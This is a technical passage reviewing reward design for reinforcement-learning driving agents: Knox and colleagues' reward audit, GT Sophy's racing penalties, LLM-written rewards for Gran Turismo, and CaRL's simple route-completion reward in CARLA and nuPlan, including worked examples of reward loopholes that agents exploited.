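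All ten rewards also left out at least one of the eight attributes. Most included time, collisions and progress in some form, but a car trained on only these terms can brake and accelerate harshly without penalty. Adding terms, however, risks counting an outcome twice. For example, a penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both count damage to the car.

For eight papers, the researchers described how they had designed the reward, and in every case they had adjusted its terms or weights until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues consider this reasonable for a separate shaping reward. Changing the true reward to suit a particular learner is a problem, because the new reward may work badly with another algorithm or a longer training run.

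### Would a realistic penalty teach a car to stay parked?

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low, since an agent crashes constantly early in training and a realistic penalty may teach it not to move. In the invented example, an agent that crashes once per kilometre earns 1 point and then loses 500,000, while a parked car loses nothing.

This can happen in practice. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that if the penalty for leaving the lane is too high, the car tends to wait for the episode to end. The paper's reward function also deducts 0.1 points at every step to keep the car moving. Haarnoja and colleagues' small humanoids likewise stood still when they learned without teachers.

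Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty that suits a beginner is wrong for a better driver. A policy that crashes once every D kilometres gains from driving only if the penalty C is below D. They therefore suggest defining the true reward with a realistic penalty but starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the car improves. The reduction in the penalty is a temporary shaping reward, and once it ends, the best policies are the same as under the true reward. A good starting policy could also help, as the teachers did for the humanoids.

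The reply answers the objection to the check, because a designer can use a realistic true reward without imposing the full penalty from the start of training. A designer who always keeps the penalty low confuses the true reward with the one used early in training, and has no record of how safe the finished car should be.

It is much less certain whether the schedule would produce a safe driver. Knox and colleagues did not test it, and they list learning from such a reward as future work. Gradual schedules have helped elsewhere, including with Jin and colleagues' humanoid soccer robots, but those robots did not have to become nearly perfect.

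An agent that drives well also learns little from a crash penalty, because it rarely crashes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their agent on about 12 days of continuous driving, which is 5,760 km at 20 km/h. A car that crashes once every 500,000 km has only about a 1% chance of crashing in that distance. The penalty then becomes a sparse reward, with the same problems of noise and credit assignment as a rare goal. A simulator can stage dangerous situations more often, and designers can penalise near misses, but that penalty is another shaping reward that needs checking.

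If the car never becomes safe enough, the rising penalty will eventually make it stay parked. The training run has then failed, but staying parked is the correct behavior for a car that cannot drive safely.

### Driving rewards since the audit

Later work has accepted much of this criticism, but designers still mostly add up reward terms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. It cites 13 papers that simply add the terms, nine that use hand-tuned weights and five that switch between rewards depending on the situation.

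One objection to a plain sum is that it doesn't prioritize any objective over another. In practice, though, the size of each term acts as its weight. The roundabout reward, for example, is a plain sum, but a collision subtracts 10 points and leaving the lane subtracts only 1. These sizes rarely have any justification beyond the fact that training worked.

The 2024 review also found faults within each category. Many papers give every collision the same penalty, whether the car bumps a post or hits a pedestrian at speed. Nine leave out comfort. None adapts its reward to the driving context, such as a city street or a highway.

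A time penalty can also conflict with safety when an obstacle blocks the road, because the car may lose more reward by waiting than by crashing. Under the roundabout reward, a waiting car loses 1 point per second, so after ten seconds it has lost as much as it would by hitting the obstacle. Leaving the lane also ends the episode, with a penalty of only 1 point.

Abouelazm and colleagues call for software that tests reward functions automatically, because they think the eight checks are hard to apply by hand. Loopholes are hard to find by hand, since they may appear only in rare traffic situations, but comparing the return of a drive that ends in a crash with that of a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic. In the 2022 paper that warned about excessive penalties, a collision subtracts 200 points, and a car at the desired speed of 8 metres per second earns about 8 points per step. A drive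 that ends in a crash after more than about 25 steps of good driving therefore has a positive return, while a parked car has a negative one.

Weighted sums have remained normal since then. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre were among the most common reward terms in CARLA research. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) still describe it as common practice to combine objectives into one number, usually with a plain or weighted sum.

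Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the sum but expressing every term in money, so that the weights have a meaning. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so if a kilometre of travel were worth $1, one death in a crash would offset 11.6 million kilometres of travel. Comfort and legal compliance are harder to price.

### Ranking objectives instead of adding them

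*Beyond Scalar Rewards* proposes ranking safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Safety covers collisions and leaving the road, while risk covers driving too close to other vehicles. Under this ranking, a large gain in comfort cannot make up for a collision, as it could in a weighted sum.

For each objective, a neural network predicts the range of returns that could follow each action, as a set of quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below one time in ten. The algorithm takes the best value at each quantile across all the actions and scores every action by how far it falls short on average:

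score(a) = −average over quantiles of (best value − value for a)

It starts with safety and removes any action whose score is worse than another's by more than a tolerance ε. It then compares the remaining actions on each later objective in turn. If several actions remain at the end, it picks one at random.

Suppose the safety scores are 0 for braking, −0.1 for driving slowly and −0.5 for driving fast. With ε = 0.2, the algorithm rules out driving fast but treats the other two as equally safe. If they also tie on risk and lane keeping, it chooses driving slowly because that makes more progress. With ε = 0.05, it keeps only braking.

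The tolerance is necessary because a strict ranking could keep the car stationary just to gain a negligible amount of clearance from other vehicles. Ranking therefore does not remove the problem of the car that never moves. Instead of weights, the designer has to choose ε, the amount of extra danger that counts as a tie, and ε does not convert directly into kilometres per crash.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the method in CARLA at three intersections the agents had not seen in training. The baselines learned from a weighted sum of the same objectives. The table gives results at traffic densities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

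| Method | Collisions | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8% / 47.2% / 53.8% | 73.7% / 51.3% / 43.4% |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 27.2% / 45.1% / 48.5% | 70.4% / 53.2% / 49.8% |
| Ranking, ε = 0.4 | 21.7% / 40.3% / 51.2% | 76.3% / 58.0% / 45.5% |
| Ranking, ε = 0.2 | 17.5% / 31.4% / 35.3% | 81.6% / 67.9% / 63.7% |
| Ranking only when choosing actions, ε = 0.2 | 13.6% / 27.7% / 33.5% | 81.6% / 64.6% / 61.2% |

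Ranking with a tolerance of ε = 0.2 reduced collisions at every traffic density, but most of the advantage in the heaviest traffic disappeared at ε = 0.4. The tolerance therefore mattered as much as the choice of weights might have. Versions that ranked the objectives but reduced each range of returns to a single number did worse than the ordinary weighted sum, so ranking alone does not explain the improvement.

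Abouelazm and colleagues prefer the version that also uses the ranking during training, because it completed more trips in the two heavier traffic conditions. But it had slightly more collisions at every traffic density than the version that used the ranking only when choosing actions. Each method had only three training runs, so these small differences are uncertain. Even the version with the fewest collisions crashed on about one in seven trips in the lightest traffic and one in three in the heaviest.

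## Car racing in Gran Turismo

The fastest car wins a race, so racing is in one respect easier to score than driving through a city. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called GT Sophy that beat some of the world's best players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation racing game. Rewarding the agent for speed was relatively simple, but rewarding it for racing fairly took much more work, because the rules about contact between cars are vague and human judges, called stewards, apply them case by case.

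Ten times a second, GT Sophy chooses how far to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Its inputs include the car's speed and tyre loads, the positions of nearby cars and a map of roughly the next six seconds of track. It learns with an actor and a critic, as DDPG does, but its critic predicts a range of possible returns instead of only the average.

### Progress in place of lap time

Lap time is the obvious true reward for a car alone on a track, but it is available only at the end of the lap. A lap of the Maggiore track takes about 114 seconds, or 1,140 steps. At GT Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896, a reward of 1 at the finish line is discounted to about seven millionths at the start of the lap. A single lap time also doesn't show in which corner the driver lost time.

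Wurman and colleagues instead rewarded the distance the car gained along the centre line of the track at each step. Every full lap earns the same total reward, the length of the track, but a faster car earns it sooner. Over a fixed period, the total reward depends only on average speed, so without discounting, the policy that makes the most progress also has the best lap times.

Discounting makes the match imperfect. A line through a corner that gains 2 metres immediately is worth more than one that gains 3 metres five seconds later, because the later 3 metres are discounted to 1.8. An agent trained with this bias could learn to brake too late and leave the corner slowly. The bias evidently did little harm to GT Sophy, since Emily Jones, one of the champions who raced against its lap times, noticed that it braked earlier than she did and left the first corner faster.

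The program measures progress from the point on the centre line nearest the car, so the car can leave the line to take the inside of a bend and still earn this reward.

However, measuring progress this way also rewards illegal shortcuts. Suppose a hairpin joins two parallel straights, each 200 metres long and 30 metres apart. A car that cuts across the grass from the start of one straight to the end of the other drives 30 metres but gains about 450 metres of progress. Wurman and colleagues therefore gave no progress reward while the car was off course, and added a penalty for leaving the track.

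### The terms of the reward

The full reward is a weighted sum. Wurman and colleagues tuned the weights by hand and used different ones for each of three tracks: Seaside, Maggiore and Sarthe.

| Term | Reward or penalty at each step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or zero while off course | Driving fast |
| Off course | Penalty: time off course × speed squared | Preventing shortcuts |
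| Wall | Penalty: time touching a wall × speed squared | Avoiding walls |
| Tyre slip | Penalty: amount of slip × its angle, added over four tyres | Keeping control of the car |
| Passing | Metres gained or lost relative to each nearby opponent | Overtaking and defending |
| Any collision | Penalty of 1 for touching another car | Avoiding contact |
| Rear-end collision | Penalty: squared difference in velocity from the car ahead | Preventing bumps from behind |
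| Unsporting collision | Penalty of 1 for contact that is probably the agent's fault | Fair racing at Sarthe |

Squaring the speed makes the off-course penalty nine times as large at 300 km/h as at 100 km/h for an excursion of the same duration. At Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, the penalties became so large that Wurman and colleagues used the speed itself instead of its square. They doubled the off-course penalty in Sarthe's first and last chicanes, where corners are easy to cut. They also omitted the tyre-slip penalty at this track.

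The passing term is necessary because the progress reward alone does not reward winning. Without the passing term, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect progress rewards rather than risk a collision. The term applies to opponents from 20 metres behind the car to 40 metres ahead. It rewards the agent for gaining ground on them and penalises it equally for losing ground. The agent therefore cannot gain extra reward by repeatedly falling back and overtaking, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent could by riding in circles.

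Discounting again leaves a small flaw in the reward, because the agent can gain from passing even when it will soon lose the place again. Suppose it gains 10 metres on an opponent, who takes them back ten seconds later. The later loss has a discounted value of only 3.5 metres, so the failed pass still earns 6.5, though keeping the position would earn the full 10. Wurman and colleagues observed GT Sophy taking the first opportunity to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving its opponent enough room to pass it back. They do not connect this to discounting, and a lack of suitable opponents in training could also explain it.

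### Who is to blame for a collision?

The game signaled when GT Sophy touched another car, but not who was at fault. Some contact is normal in racing, and a careful driver can still hit a car that brakes unexpectedly early. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the developers changed the collision penalties several times.

The developers first penalised every collision. The agent sometimes braked unnecessarily near other cars or gave way when they approached, because keeping away from them was the surest way to avoid a penalty. To demonstrate the effect, the developers trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone, much like the parked car in Knox and colleagues' audit.

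The developers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a program to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. With every version of the rules, the agent found a way to hit opponents without a penalty. Sony AI does not list these loopholes, but a rule that always blames the car behind, for instance, would let a driver brake sharply in front of an opponent without being penalised.

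GT Sophy first raced against champions in public in July 2021. Just over a week earlier, the agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively in a test against expert drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The drivers said that the stewards would disqualify such agents for poor sportsmanship.

In the remaining week, the team adopted the three collision terms in the table. The small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes. The other two penalized clearly bad driving more heavily without making the agent avoid every nearby car. The rear-end penalty grows with the square of the difference in speed, so quadrupling the difference makes the penalty 16 times as large.

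A penalty for any contact made the early agents timid, but later agents stayed competitive under the same penalty. Sony AI attributes this to the later agents' better driving and better training opponents. This fits Knox and colleagues' argument that a penalty too high for a beginner can suit a better driver.

Racing against copies of itself did not prepare GT Sophy for human mistakes. A human may brake slightly earlier than the agent would, and if the agent hits that car from behind, the stewards penalise the agent. The developers therefore trained it against a mix of earlier agents and the game's own, slower drivers.

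Wurman and colleagues tested these choices in simulated races between teams of four. Agents trained only against the game's own drivers became too aggressive, while those trained against aggressive opponents became uncompetitive. Sony AI suggests that the agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to expect a collision whenever another car was near. All these agents had the same reward, so the reward alone did not determine how fairly they raced. But removing parts of the collision penalty did make agents notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

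### Two events against champions

GT Sophy was faster than humans on an empty track. Three top drivers each tried to beat its lap time on a different track, and lost by 1.5 seconds at Seaside, 0.2 at Maggiore and 1.8 at Sarthe. The agent learned to get around a track within a few hours and to beat 95% of recorded human players in a day or two. It then took at least another nine days of training to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap times.

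In the team races, four copies of GT Sophy faced four of the best Japanese players. The table gives the points, which count double at Sarthe.

| Races | July: GT Sophy | July: humans | October: GT Sophy | October: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore | 40 | 38 | 54 | 24 |
| Sarthe | 30 | 48 | 50 | 28 |
| Total | 70 | 86 | 104 | 52 |

In July, the stewards gave the agents two collision penalties and one warning, compared with one penalty for the humans. The agents no longer raced too aggressively, but at Sarthe they were too cautious. They failed to catch opponents who were well ahead, and one braked while a human was passing it.

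Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the hesitation mainly to the agents' inputs and training, rather than to collision penalties that had become too high. One input indicated only whether any car was within 75 metres ahead, and the agents slowed down in response even when the other car was too far away to matter. In training, they had also rarely met opponents 30 to 75 metres ahead, or opponents capable of passing them back.

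The developers removed that input, added practice situations and trained against better opponents. They also replaced separate policies for empty track and traffic with a single policy, because an agent had spun off the track when it switched between them in a corner. Wurman and colleagues mention only small changes to the rewards between the two events. The developers had mainly revised the collision penalties before July, so that revision cannot explain the improvement from 70 points to 104.

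GT Sophy won all three October races, but it still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, where the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The start there was so difficult that the agents used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one afterwards. Even so, the leading GT Sophy car collided with a human player's car in the first chicane and fell to last place before recovering to win.

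Training produced thousands of saved policies, which differed slightly in speed and behaviour. To choose which ones would race, the developers filtered them by lap time, collisions and performance in set situations, rather than by reward. A committee then reviewed the results and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. People therefore judged sportsmanship directly after training.

Other ablations show that the off-course penalty and the passing reward both improved performance. Agents trained without the off-course penalty left the track more often and drove slower laps. GT Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap at Maggiore without a critic that predicted a range of returns.

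### Language models as reward writers

GT Sophy has since become a permanent opponent in Gran Turismo 7. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the agent's reward as the product of years of design and experiment. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tried to replace much of this work with language models. They gave the system a single instruction, to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

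The system works in rounds:

1. A language model receives the instruction and a description of the game's variables, and writes ten reward functions as computer code. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms, and the model also chooses the weights.
2. A filter keeps the five functions that agree best with earlier judgements of which driving was better.
3. The system trains an agent with each of the five, for a fifth of GT Sophy's usual training time.
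4. A model that processes images and text compares every pair of agents, using video and driving data from the start of a race. A language model then picks the better agent in each pair from the descriptions.
5. A person watches the highest-ranked agent and writes comments, which the language model uses to revise the reward.

After four rounds, the system trains a final agent for the full time. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times, using one car on the Maggiore track. They also tested a version that wrote only one reward per round, as the earlier method Text2Reward does, and another that replaced the person's comments with a language model's.

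Each final agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Ma and colleagues counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Method | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
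| One reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The system could therefore match or beat the handmade reward, but it did so in only three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and one could easily be chance. Human comments had a much clearer effect on conduct. If they made no difference, a gap as large as ten valid agents against three would appear only about three times in 1,000.

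The test also covers only part of what made GT Sophy hard to design. Time spent in contact is a rough measure of sportsmanship, because a brief bump can knock an opponent off the track and aggressive blocking may involve no contact. The game's built-in drivers are weaker opponents than the 2021 champions, and no stewards judged the final agents.

### Where people were still needed

The automatic comparisons were fairly reliable. Ten people who knew the game agreed with one another on 79% of pairs, and the model's choices matched theirs on 74%. The match was 71% when the model had only the driving data and 63% when it had only video. The model therefore relied mainly on driving data from the game, which a designer on a real track might not have.

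The filter probably contributed little. It needs about 100 earlier comparisons to predict clearly better than chance which reward will work, but it had none in the first round, and each round produced only ten.

People still mattered most for noticing bad behaviour. One of the researchers wrote all the human comments, and without them the rewards tended to get worse from round to round. Ma and colleagues also had to name and explain the game's variables clearly for the language model, and they reused GT Sophy's learning algorithm and settings.

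The generated rewards mostly used familiar terms. All 200 that Ma and colleagues analysed covered progress, collisions and leaving the track. More than half also rewarded staying near the centre line. A similar term kept cars off the best line in the racing game that Knox and colleagues audited. By then, GT Sophy's reward also included new penalties for abrupt steering. It still combined a penalty for any contact with a more complex one designed to determine fault.

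Finding the right weights for the reward terms was harder than finding the terms themselves. Ma and colleagues could make nearly all the generated rewards correlate almost perfectly with their best one on a set of recorded drives by adjusting only the weights. But an agent retrained with one of these adjusted rewards finished higher and collided more. Two rewards can match on almost every recorded step and still differ in the rare situations where cars touch.

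The search also takes a lot of computation. Training one GT Sophy agent takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations, and four rounds of five agents require four times as much training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) includes the method in a benchmark of 14 reward-design methods, most of which use language models. Ma and colleagues also used their system to train agents to race in reverse and to drift through corners. One attempt at each was enough to satisfy human viewers, although there was no handmade reward for comparison.

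## City driving in CARLA: a detailed reward against a simple one

GT Sophy's reward had eight terms, even though all the cars on a race track go the same way. City driving adds oncoming traffic, junctions, traffic lights and pedestrians, and most designers have handled these by adding more terms to the reward. Some early work instead rewarded a car only for distance.

### Distance on an empty road

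In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used DDPG to teach a real car to follow its lane along 250 metres of private road. The car, a two-seat Renault Twizy, had one camera and a speed limit of 10 km/h. Its reward at each step was its forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over. Without discounting, the return is therefore the distance the car drives before the safety driver intervenes.

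A car that drove straight ahead needed a takeover every 23 metres on average. After 35 training episodes, which took 37 minutes, the learned policy averaged 143 metres between takeovers. Another version, which compressed each image with a second network, drove the whole road without a takeover after only 11 episodes. Together, those episodes covered 196 metres, less than the length of the road. However, Kendall and colleagues had already found good training settings in a simulator, and they report only the best result for each version.

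This reward is dense in the sense used so far, because the car earns something whenever it moves forward. They call it "incredibly sparse" because takeovers become rarer as the car improves. The reward is also simple, because it counts only one thing. A reward of 1 for arriving would be just as simple, but sparse.

Kendall and colleagues chose not to reward the car for staying near the lane centre, because a system trained that way can only be as good as the designer's intuition. They also acknowledged that their own reward does not depend on a destination, so a car could avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK.

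Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) write in *CaRL* that simple rewards had worked only where nothing else moved, as on empty roads, in indoor navigation and in solo racing. In traffic, the right action is often to brake, which immediately reduces the reward of a car that is rewarded for speed. Braking may prevent a crash a few seconds later, but a car early in training crashes for many other reasons and will struggle to learn that braking helped.

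Leaving progress out of the reward does not help either. Jaeger and colleagues describe a system whose reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. Under that reward, staying parked is an optimal policy if other traffic reacts to the car. The system drove only because it also imitated human drivers and because the recorded traffic in its simulator would run into a parked car.

### Roach and the rules inside its reward

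In 2020, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde introduced a denser reward for CARLA. Hand-written rules calculate the speed, position and heading the car should have at each moment, and the car earns reward for being close to them. The best-known version was used to train Roach, short for "RL coach", in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021). Zhang, Liniger and colleagues trained Roach so that camera-based drivers could learn by imitating it. Roach's input is a map-like image from above, which the simulator draws from the true positions of everything nearby.

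| Term | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − (difference from the desired speed ÷ 6 m/s) |
| Position | −0.5 for each metre from the centre line of the route |
| Heading | −1 for each radian away from the direction of the route |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changes by more than 0.01 |
| Collision, red light or stop sign violation | −1 − speed in m/s, and the episode ends |
| More than 3.5 metres off the route, or blocked for 90 seconds | −1, and the episode ends |

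The desired speed is 6 metres per second on a clear road and falls to zero as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light. Zhang and colleagues say this term helped training substantially, but they found that flaws in the obstacle rules caused driving errors. On multi-lane roads, Roach slowed down for cars in neighbouring lanes because the rules counted them as obstacles. It also tended to collide after right turns, because the rules checked only a narrow sector ahead and missed vehicles and pedestrians to the right. Zhang and colleagues suggested using a better detector or removing these rules from the reward.

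Jaeger and colleagues found another fault when they retrained Roach. After about two million steps, one agent stopped at a green light and waited. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward of 1 per step, as much as a car driving perfectly on a clear road. Lights in CARLA often have long reds and short greens, so a car that waits through the green soon earns the full speed reward again.

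For example, suppose a light is green for 10 seconds and red for 30, with ten steps a second and γ = 0.99. A car that waits from the start of the green phase gets no reward for 100 steps and then 1 per step for the next 300. If it keeps waiting, its return is about 35. Perfect driving returns about 100, so waiting is not the best policy. But a car that drives perfectly and then crashes at 6 metres per second must drive for about five seconds before the crash to beat 35, so a car early in training that crashes sooner would get a higher return by staying at the light.

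The 90-second limit on standing still does little to prevent this, because a penalty of 1 that is 900 steps away has a discounted value of about 0.0001.

Many of the retrained agents eventually learned not to wait at green lights but still slowed down for them. One slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then accelerated to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume it was trying to catch the next red light.

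### Route completion as the only source of reward

Jaeger and colleagues replaced all this with one source of reward, the percentage of the route that the car completes in each step:

r = route completed × soft penalties − terminal penalty

Each soft penalty is a factor between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies them together. The factor for speeding falls steadily from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. The others are:

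- **Lane position:** from 1 on the lane centre to 0 on the lane marking, except in junctions.
- **Wrong side of the road or sidewalk:** 0.
- **Near miss:** 0.5 for the next 500 steps, if a forecast shows a collision within a second.
- **Comfort:** between 0.5 and 1 for the next 500 steps, depending on how many of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning the car has exceeded.

Serious infractions end the episode, so the car loses any reward it could still have earned. Collisions and red light violations also carry a terminal penalty of 1, while the other serious infractions, such as leaving the road or taking a wrong turn, carry no extra penalty.

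On a 1 km route with a 30 km/h limit, a car driving at the limit covers 0.83 metres in a tenth of a second and earns 0.083 points. At 34 km/h it covers 0.94 metres, but the speeding factor is 0.5, so it earns only 0.047. If it has also exceeded three comfort limits, a further factor of 0.75 reduces this to 0.035. The car cannot drive the same metres again, so it cannot recover the lost points. By contrast, the original CARLA reward returned the sidewalk penalty when the car left the sidewalk.

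This reward is dense because the car earns something at almost every step in which it moves properly along its route. Jaeger and colleagues therefore did not show that an agent can learn city driving from a sparse reward. At 30 km/h and γ = 0.99, the return from the start of the route is about 8.3 points. If the car instead received all 100 points on arrival, two minutes and 1,200 steps later, the return from the start would be about 0.0006 points.

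Three principles guided the design:

1. The total reward is finite. A route is worth 100 points, so a car cannot earn more by waiting at a light.
2. The reward specifies what the car should do, not how it should do it.
3. The best possible policy under the reward is also the best under the benchmark's metric.

The reward does not fully follow the second principle. The factor for lane position rewards a way of driving, which Knox and colleagues would call shaping. Jaeger and colleagues included it because agents without it learned to drive but ignored the lanes. The reward has a simple structure but still contains many design decisions, including six conditions that can end an episode and five soft penalties, which include comfort limits that the designers set by hand.

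The third principle concerns only perfect driving. The metric is CARLA's Driving Score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that completes 80% of a route with two infractions, each with a penalty factor of 0.65, scores 80 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 34. The reward and the metric both give a perfect drive 100 points, but they can rank imperfect drives differently.

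Both rewards also rank a crash halfway along the route above staying parked, so both fail Knox and colleagues' check on this point. Under the simple reward, the crash earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and the parked car earns 0. The margin is even larger under Roach's reward. Jaeger and colleagues kept the terminal penalty small so that an agent early in training would not score less for driving than for staying parked. On a 1 km route, the penalty cancels the reward for ten metres of progress.

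### The mini-batch experiment

PPO gathers a batch of experience, divides it into mini-batches and updates the network once for each. A larger mini-batch gives a less noisy update and makes the work easier to share among many simulators and processors. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards at two mini-batch sizes, using the same training settings from earlier work on Atari games. These settings had already improved Roach's score from 22 to 34.

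The test routes were 1 to 2 km long, and each contained 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the Driving Score over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the usual size of 256, the simple reward did worse than Roach's, as earlier researchers would have expected. At 1,024, the simple reward improved by 17 points and Roach's failed almost completely. The simple reward's best result is only 4 points above Roach's best, and with five runs each and this much spread, that difference could easily be chance.

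Jaeger and colleagues attribute the failure to a local optimum, a policy that is better than any slightly different one but far from the best. On many routes, the agent with Roach's reward learned not to drive. A stationary car loses nothing for position and heading if it is already in its lane. A car that moves before it can steer soon drifts, and once it is more than 2 metres from the centre line, the position penalty exceeds the largest possible speed reward. Under the simple reward, the car has to move to earn anything, and even a clumsy first few metres usually earn something.

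Jaeger and colleagues suggest that small mini-batches help because their noisy updates can push an agent out of a local optimum. A mini-batch four times as large halves the random error in each update. They did not measure the noise or test their hypothesis separately.

### Other possible causes

Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much experience before each round of updates, which also meant fewer updates. If both versions trained for 10 million steps, updates fell from about 156,000 to 39,000. By the end of training, the failed agent had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, so it may have been learning slowly rather than permanently stuck. The simple reward did better with the same reduction, so fewer updates alone cannot explain why the larger mini-batch affected the two rewards differently.

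The original Roach also had training hints that this version apparently lacked. When an episode ended in a collision, Zhang and colleagues' method nudged the actions of the last 100 steps towards braking, and when the car had been blocked, it nudged them towards accelerating. Jaeger and colleagues list these hints as switched off in the Atari settings. The agent did well without them at a mini-batch size of 256, but at 1,024 it failed by not driving, which the hint to accelerate was designed to prevent.

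The two rewards differ in when they end an episode as well as in their number of terms. Roach's episodes end when the car is 3.5 metres from the lane that a route planner has chosen, while the simple reward allows 30 metres. Roach's is also the only detailed reward in the experiment, although *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* covers nearly one hundred CARLA studies. The result shows that one widely used reward fails with large mini-batches under these settings, but other sums of driving terms might not.

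Jaeger and colleagues limit the claim to PPO, which learns from sums of observed rewards. They expect that the simple reward may be harder to learn from with methods based on Q-learning, which rely more on the reward at each step.

### Training on 300 million steps

The simple reward's main advantage is that it allowed much longer training. Jaeger and colleagues raised the mini-batch to 16,384 and trained for 300 million steps, which took a week on eight graphics cards. The Driving Score rose from 31 ± 7 for the same design at 10 million steps to 64 ± 2, averaged over three runs.

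The starting score of 31 was lower than the earlier 38 because the car's input image had changed. Roach's image covers 30 metres ahead and 8 metres behind, which is too little to react to traffic at up to 80 km/h. The new image covers 78 metres ahead and 50 behind, and it shows the planned route only inside junctions. When the route was visible everywhere, the car followed it into badly timed lane changes, even though the new reward allowed it to choose its own lane. The inputs could therefore cause a fault that had seemed to come from the reward.

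The table compares complete systems on the same routes. All of them receive true positions from the simulator instead of camera images.

| System | How it drives | Driving Score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Simple reward, 300 million steps | 64 ± 2 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Detailed reward, 10 million steps | 22 ± 14 | 77% |
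| Think2Drive | Detailed reward, with a learned simulator | 7 | 39% |

PDM-Lite also receives the type and settings of each dangerous situation in advance and applies special rules to some of them, which would be impossible on a real road. CaRL drove 31% faster than PDM-Lite on average, but it often missed highway exits, and cars that ran red lights hit it from behind.

The 42-point gap between CaRL and Roach can't be attributed to the reward alone, because CaRL also had 30 times as much experience, a wider view and several changes to its network. A fairer test would train with Roach's reward for 300 million steps with small mini-batches. Jaeger and colleagues do not report such a run, which would take about four weeks on one graphics card at the speed of the earlier runs. Think2Drive's score of 7 comes from their reconstruction of it, since its code was not public.

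### A sum that worked in nuPlan

Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL in nuPlan, a simulator that starts each 15-second scene from a recording of real traffic. In some tests the other cars replay the recording, and in others they react to CaRL's driving. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, safety, speed and comfort.

| System | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
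| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL, simple reward, 500 million steps | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, summed reward, 1 billion steps | 93.9 | 93.1 |

With the simple reward, CaRL beat the best earlier learned planner but not PDM-Closed. For the last row, Jaeger and colleagues added progress, speed, comfort and distance from collisions instead of multiplying them, using the same weights as nuPlan's metric. This version beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic, but it also trained on twice as much experience, so the summed reward may not account for all of the gain.

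A sum of terms can therefore work with large mini-batches (8,192 in this case). Jaeger and colleagues explain that nuPlan's cars start at the speed of the recorded human driver, so the agent cannot settle into never driving. In CARLA, where cars start from rest, early tests with the same kind of sum went badly. The starting conditions of an episode, as well as the reward, thus affect whether an agent gets trapped in a local optimum.

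The simple reward needed a change for nuPlan too. A car can finish its route before the 15 seconds are over, and it would then have no reason to avoid a crash. Jaeger and colleagues therefore assigned 60 of the 100 points to survival and 40 to the original reward. A parked car now earns 60 points, and one that crashes halfway through the time and the route earns about 50, so this version passes the check that the CARLA version fails. It still encourages a lot of risk, since driving has a higher expected return than parking once about 21% of drives succeed.

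### Challenges since 2025

CaRL led the learned planners in CARLA only briefly. *PlanT 2.0* (2025), which learns by imitation, scored 74.7 ± 1.1 on the same routes and completed 98.8% of them on average. It also beat PDM-Lite. A planner could therefore score highly without a good reward, at least where it had a strong hand-written driver to imitate.

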